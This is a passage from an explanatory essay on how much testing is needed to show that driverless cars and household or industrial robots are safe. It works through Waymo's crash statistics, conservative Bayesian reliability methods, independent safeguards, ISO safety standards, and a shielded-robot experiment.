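| Atlanta | 8.6 | 100% | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 94.8% | 58 | 3 |

The exact Poisson interval for a count of 3 is 0.62 to 8.77. Waymo's rate is therefore between one serious crash in 438 million miles and one in 31 million, compared with the benchmark of one in 4.7 million. If the benchmark is correct, Waymo's cars have 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

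The count of 3 could still rise because Waymo includes a crash in this category only after a police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't obtain the report in time. With three more crashes, the reduction would be between 77% and 96%. Waymo also publishes a list of individual crashes, with the report numbers from its filings to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, so outsiders can check the totals.

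Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be estimated more precisely. The published figures imply about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with 1,024 expected, a reduction of 82%. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169. The figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

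The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, with a 5.2% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would just miss the 95% standard.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of those crashes were fatal. The upper bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none were fatal and 2.86 if all three were. These bounds are only roughly comparable with RAND's figure, which counts deaths rather than crashes and covers all roads, including motorways. On this evidence, the death rate of Waymo's cars could be far below that of human drivers or somewhat above it.

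Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely if the same kinds of crash cause both. Waymo also cites a study in which it simulated its system in fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But replaying human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

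### Objections to the comparison

Some critics say the average human driver is too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving people actually do, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

A rough adjustment suggests that this objection doesn't change the conclusion about serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock cite a figure of 41% for the share of fatal crashes that involve alcohol. If the benchmark for serious crashes were 41% lower, human drivers would have had 34 crashes instead of 58, and the upper limit of Waymo's interval would still be only about a quarter of that. Waymo also cites an insurance study, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years.

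Another weakness of the benchmark is that people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report every injury crash it knows of. Waymo therefore raises the benchmark for crashes with any injury. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmark for serious injuries, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, the comparison slightly understates the reduction in serious injuries.

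Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a typical crash involves more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would overstate its crash rate relative to human drivers by a factor of about 1.7.

The mix of roads could bias the comparison in either direction. The benchmark for serious crashes is about four times higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and crash rates also vary within each city. Waymo uses human crashes from the same counties, leaves out motorways, and weights each area by how much its cars drive there. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. None of its cities has much snow, so the record can't be used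 to predict how safely its cars would drive on ice.

Empty cars could also lower the injury rate, since a taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82%.

Remote staff can respond to requests for help from Waymo's cars in unusual situations, but they don't drive the cars. Waymo treats this assistance as part of the system, which is reasonable for measuring the safety of the service, but the crash record wouldn't apply to the same software without the staff.

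The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that recent versions account for most of the miles, that splitting the data would leave too little for each version, and that it assesses every new version before release. Splitting the data would indeed leave too little. A human driver would have a 12% chance of driving 10 million miles without a serious crash, so a version with that record could still be no better than a human driver.

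The result for serious injuries holds unless the benchmark is more than six times too high. The errors described here seem too small to cause that, even combined. The evidence for fewer serious injuries is therefore strong on the kinds of roads where Waymo operates.

### A comparable record for robots

A large fleet builds up exposure quickly. A thousand robots doing 20 tasks a day in people's homes would complete the 219,000 tasks from the earlier home-robot example in 11 days.

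But the residents would bear the risk of the test. Cautiously counting arrangements instead of trials would also treat those 11 days as 1,000 observations, one for each home. Even with no dangerous failures, the robot could still do something dangerous within 11 days in up to 0.3% of homes. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with regulations that can change as evidence comes in.

To make the record useful, each robot would have to log its working hours, its hours within reach of a person, the types of task it performed, its software version and every intervention. A car's odometer automatically records distance driven, which is one measure of exposure, but a kitchen robot would need a rule for whether time spent waiting counts as exposure.

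A human benchmark would be harder to build. Police reports and state mileage estimates make one possible for driving, at least for crashes that people report. For cooking, hospital records could be used to count serious burns, but someone would also have to estimate how many hours people spend cooking. Both records would also have to count the same kinds of injury. If the robot's log included every hot splash and the human record included only hospital visits, the robot would look much worse than it was.

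Finally, reporting would have to be compulsory, because a company that chooses which of its robots' shifts to publish can leave out the bad ones. NHTSA requires operators of driverless cars to report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, and it can investigate inconsistencies. A similar rule for robots could cover any injury and any contact with a person that exceeds a set force.

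Supervised workplace trials would be a natural place to start. TechSpot reports that South Korea has approved one in which 20 humanoid robots will share factory space with people, with additional safeguards. If each robot works eight hours a day for 250 days, the trial will produce 40,000 robot-hours in a year. If there were no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one per 13,000 robot-hours, or about one for every seven years of full-time work by a robot.

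## Using prior knowledge and independent safeguards

Aviation and nuclear engineers also struggled to run enough tests around 1990, as computers took over flight controls and reactor protection. They needed failure rates far too low to measure, so they looked for ways to combine test results with other knowledge about a system, and for designs that required less reliability from any single part.

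### The limits of testing alone

Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

No practical test can demonstrate a failure probability as low as one in a billion per ten-hour flight. In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that waiting for a single failure at this rate would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

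Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, 1,000 hours without a failure imply a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without one. For the same test to imply a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, the observer must have already believed before the test that the system could run for close to a million hours without failing.

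Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of only 3.6. Frequent faults show up early, so the faults left for later testing are the rare ones.

These results don't imply one fixed limit for every system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never proposed one. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but confidence in the results depended more on whether the test setup could be trusted to detect failures.

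### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier knowledge, but engineers can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. They may be able to defend a single statement, for example that they are 90% sure the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 trials. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence after the test.

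Suppose the engineers want to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the policy completes n trials without a failure. The worst-case prior follows from asking where to put each part of their belief:

- The 90% must lie somewhere between zero and 1 in 100,000. A clean record is least likely at the upper end, so putting all 90% there gives the claim the least support.
- The other 10% could lie anywhere above 1 in 100,000. Any of it below 1 in 10,000 would support the claim, so the worst case puts none there.
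- Above 1 in 10,000, a clean record is most likely just past the boundary. A policy there is the hardest to tell from a good one, so the whole 10% goes there.

Only two possible failure rates remain, and Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = 0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)^n]

With 10,000 clean trials, the first product is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the second is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.814/0.851, or 95.7%. Without a prior, the rule of three requires about 30,000 clean trials for 95% confidence, which describes how often the method errs, not the probability that the claim is true.

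The saving depends on how sure the engineers were at the start:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. In the main example, the engineers start with odds of 9 to 1 (90%) that the claim is true, and 10,000 trials raise them only to about 22 to 1 (96%). If the engineers were overconfident and should have started at 50%, the same trials would give 71%. The test is unlikely to expose their mistake, because a policy that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 37% chance of passing it.

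A single failure drastically reduces confidence in the claim. Suppose the policy fails once in the 10,000 trials, and the engineers assume only that its failure rate can't be below one in a billion. The worst-case prior now places the 90% probability at one in a billion, where even one failure would be extremely unlikely, so confidence in the claim drops to about 0.02%. That seems too pessimistic to reflect what most engineers actually believe. They could avoid it by justifying a more detailed prior, for example by stating how likely the rate is to lie between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

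### RAND's question with a prior

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues proved the worst-case result for tests with or without failures and applied it to driverless cars. If developers were already 90% sure that their cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, they would need 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers, instead of RAND's 275 million. If they were only 10% sure, they would need 476 million.

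After a death, the conservative method can require much more driving than an ordinary Bayesian analysis. Supporting a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death requires 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence.

Developers can therefore rely on the 69 million mile figure only if they can justify being 90% sure of an extremely low death rate before the road test. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying such strong beliefs is still an unsolved problem. They also show that no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a lower death rate than the one originally believed, because the worst-case prior allows for the possibility that the cars only just achieve that rate. The method is more practical for modest targets, such as a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for inspection vehicles on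 offshore rigs.

### When a clean record becomes suspicious

All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt that assumption in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They model the test with two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that one failure follows another, and again look for the worst case.

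Suppose the engineers in the main example allow a 5% chance that trial outcomes are positively correlated. In the worst case, that entire 5% is the probability of a policy whose failure rate is just above 1 in 10,000 and whose trials either all succeed or all fail. Such a policy would almost certainly pass a test of any length. Confidence in the claim then rises from 90% to a peak of 92.9% after about 22,000 clean trials and never reaches 95%. It falls to 87% after 100,000 clean trials and 47% after 300,000.

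After enough trials without a failure, further successes lower confidence in the policy because a faulty test becomes the more likely explanation. Even a policy that fails on average once in 100,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials may be too easy, or the scoring may miss failures.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that an assessor can sometimes be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. Confidence also stops falling if the engineers believe beforehand that the software has no faults. That belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown program, but not for a neural network that steers a robot from camera images.

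Perfect correlation across 300,000 trials is an extreme possibility, and evaluators can check for it by drawing a new initial condition for each trial and staging a few known failures to see whether the scoring catches them. Running more trials under the same conditions would not rule out perfect correlation.

### Predicting the next trials

Users may care more about the chance of getting through the next month without a failure than about the failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to derive the lowest probability that a system will complete its next m runs without a failure, given its test record and the partial beliefs the assessor can justify.

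The table compares a calculation that uses a uniform prior with a conservative one that keeps only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. It shows how many test runs each method requires for a 99% chance of completing the next 46 runs.

| Failures in the test | Uniform prior | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
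| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |

When no failures occur, the exact shape of the uniform prior changes the amount of testing required by a factor of ten. An assessor who chose that prior for convenience would be relying on information that nobody had. If the prior beliefs are vaguer than these, one failure can make the target impossible to reach, no matter how many runs without failure follow.

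### What an update does to old evidence

When a test run fails, engineers usually fix the cause and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. In the table above, the conservative total after one failure is 52,320 runs, about 5,500 more than for a test with no failures.

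Assuming that the fix changed nothing is cautious only if the fix didn't make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit. This is a particular concern for learned policies, because retraining on new demonstrations of one task can change their behaviour in others.

A system that has improved over time can still get worse with its next update. Zhao and colleagues fitted trend models to 51 months of data from Waymo's test cars, which handed control back to a human driver 528 times in that period. The better models predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next handover. Such forecasts are useful for planning tests, but a model fitted to earlier versions can't detect that the latest update broke something until the cars fail.

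Trials of the old version can still provide some evidence about the new one if engineers have reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Suppose they are 95% sure of that, and their doubt about the update is unrelated to their doubt about the old version. The 95.7% confidence from the main example then becomes at least 0.95 × 95.7%, or 91%. After five such updates without new trials, the guaranteed confidence is only 74%. A company that updates its robots every month would need regular testing to maintain its original confidence.

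### Where a prior could come from

A developer could cite its track record as evidence that a new policy is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, with a uniform prior, a development method needs eight successes in eight projects to have a 90% chance of succeeding on the next. But if "success" means a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, confirming each one by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or 2.4 million for all eight. The new policy would also have to resemble the earlier ones, and there is no accepted way to measure similarity for software.

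Prior confidence may also come from compliance with a strict development standard. Salako and Zhao describe, as an example, an assessor who is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, partly because the developers had to meet a demanding safety integrity level, a grade in the standard IEC 61508. However, Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that even the standard's users disagreed about what meeting a grade proved about the finished system.

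Mathematical proof would be stronger, but existing tools can analyse only neural networks far smaller than the models that now control robots. Simulation results have the weaknesses described earlier, especially when the paired physical trials contain no dangerous failures.

None of these sources seems able to justify 90% confidence in a dangerous-failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for a large learned policy by itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a separate safety system that performs a simple task, such as stopping the vehicle, and doesn't rely on machine learning. Engineers can examine and test such a system with conventional methods.

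### How a safeguard divides the problem

A safeguard stops or limits the robot whatever the policy commands. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement once in 100 hours, and the safeguard misses 1 in 10,000 of them. Then

harm rate = 1/100 per hour × 1/10,000 = once in a million hours

Showing directly that the robot causes harm less than once per million hours would take about three million hours of operation without harm. Estimating the policy's rate of dangerous movements and the safeguard's probability of missing one separately would take far less testing. Ten thousand hours of operation around dummies would produce about 100 dangerous movements, enough to estimate the policy's rate to within 20%. For the safeguard, 30,000 staged challenges without a miss would support a miss probability below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At ten seconds each, these challenges would take 83 hours.

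Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station divided its target in a similar way. The target for its whole protection system was no more than 1 failure in 10 million demands. According to Salako and Zhao, the target was 1 in 1,000 for the software-based primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary system. By the rule of three, showing that each system meets its own target takes about 3,000 and 30,000 tests without a failure, while testing the combined target directly would take 30 million.

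Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the safeguard covers the hazard. A force limiter can stop an arm from crushing a hand, but it can't detect that the arm is about to tip hot soup over someone. If spills make up 5% of the dangerous movements, harm occurs about once in 2,000 hours, 500 times as often as the calculation above suggests.

The safeguard's misses must also be independent of the policy's errors. Suppose both rely on cameras that are blinded by low sun, and the policy makes a dangerous movement about once in 100 hours. If 1% of those movements happen in low sun and the safeguard misses all of them, harm occurs about once in 10,000 hours. Staged challenges in ordinary light would not reveal the problem.

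Butler and Finelli explain why testing can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. In their example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But even if they really failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. In an experiment that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict, because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another.

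Testing the safeguard only on the policy's own dangerous movements takes as long as testing for harm directly. If the policy makes one such movement per 100 hours, collecting 30,000 of them takes three million hours. Evaluators therefore have to base the case for independence mostly on the design, such as separate sensors, separate power and a different physical principle. They can add staged challenges in the conditions where the policy does worst.

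A very simple safeguard allows a different argument, because it may contain no design faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's architecture can reduce the assessor's calculation to simple arithmetic. In the robot example, an engineer who is 99% sure that the safeguard has no design faults can assume that a faulty one would miss everything. The expected harm rate from such faults is then at most 1/100 × 1%, or once in 10,000 hours. This bound is much weaker than once in a million, but it doesn't require independent misses. It excludes harm from broken components and from hazards that the safeguard doesn't cover.

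Test results for an unchanged safeguard remain useful after the policy is updated. But Zhao and colleagues caution that the new policy can make different errors, so the safeguard may face situations that the old policy rarely produced.

### Performance levels for safety functions

Industrial safety standards set reliability targets for safeguards. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines five performance levels, a to e, based partly on how often a safety function fails dangerously. Level d corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours, and level e is ten times stricter.

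These are rates per hour, so comparing them with a share of missed movements requires knowing how long a fault goes unnoticed. Suppose a safeguard fails about once in a million hours, at the edge of level d, and nobody notices until the policy's next dangerous movement, which comes 100 hours later on average. The safeguard is then down for about 100 hours in every million, so it misses 1 in 10,000 dangerous movements, as in the example above. A daily check would find most faults sooner and reduce that share.

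ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, includes requirements for safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits. A manufacturer can use these requirements to support its estimate of how often a safeguard fails, but it still needs a separate estimate of how often the policy makes dangerous movements. Even a perfectly reliable speed limit offers little protection against a dropped pan. The standard also doesn't cover household robots.

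### Eighteen trials with a shield

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, tested a safeguard on a wheeled robot that drove through a room to a goal given in words. They split the policy in two. A large model interpreted the instruction and passed a short list of numbers to a small neural network, which also received distances from a laser scanner and chose the robot's movements.

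The small network is simple enough to analyse mathematically. A verification program searches for combinations of inputs where the network always chooses a safe movement, whatever numbers the large model sends. For those inputs, safety is independent of whether the large model's interpretation is correct. For the physical robot, the program certified 77.1% of the possible inputs. For the rest, a program called a shield checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones.

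The robot had no collisions in 18 trials with the shield and collided in 5 of 18 trials (27.8%) without it. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would occur in the unshielded trials 2.3% of the time, or 4.5% if we also count the chance of all five occurring in the shielded trials. The experiment is therefore evidence that the shield reduces collisions, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

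The success rate was 61.1% (11 out of 18) in both cases, so the shield apparently turned collisions into harmless failures without helping the robot finish more often. In simulation, it sometimes lowered the success rate. With one large model, it eliminated collisions but reduced successes from 80.1% to 68.2%.

Zero collisions in 18 trials is consistent with a collision rate of up to 15% at 95% confidence. The trials provide even weaker evidence about the shield's own miss rate. If the robot would have collided in about five of them without the shield, the shield was tested only about five times, and zero misses in five tests is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. If the shield continued to be tested that often, showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 108,000 trials.

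The mathematical analysis adds evidence that the trials can't provide, but it has limits. For the physical robot, the target was 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. This is a share of the inputs in that region, so a robot that often encountered the unsafe ones could be unsafe much more than 0.5% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the scanner is correctly calibrated.

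The analysis covers only hazards that engineers can define in terms of the safety sensors' readings. Corsi and colleagues give an example that falls outside it, a glass placed too close to the edge of a table. Recognising that danger requires understanding the camera image, which the system does with a large model that nobody can yet verify.
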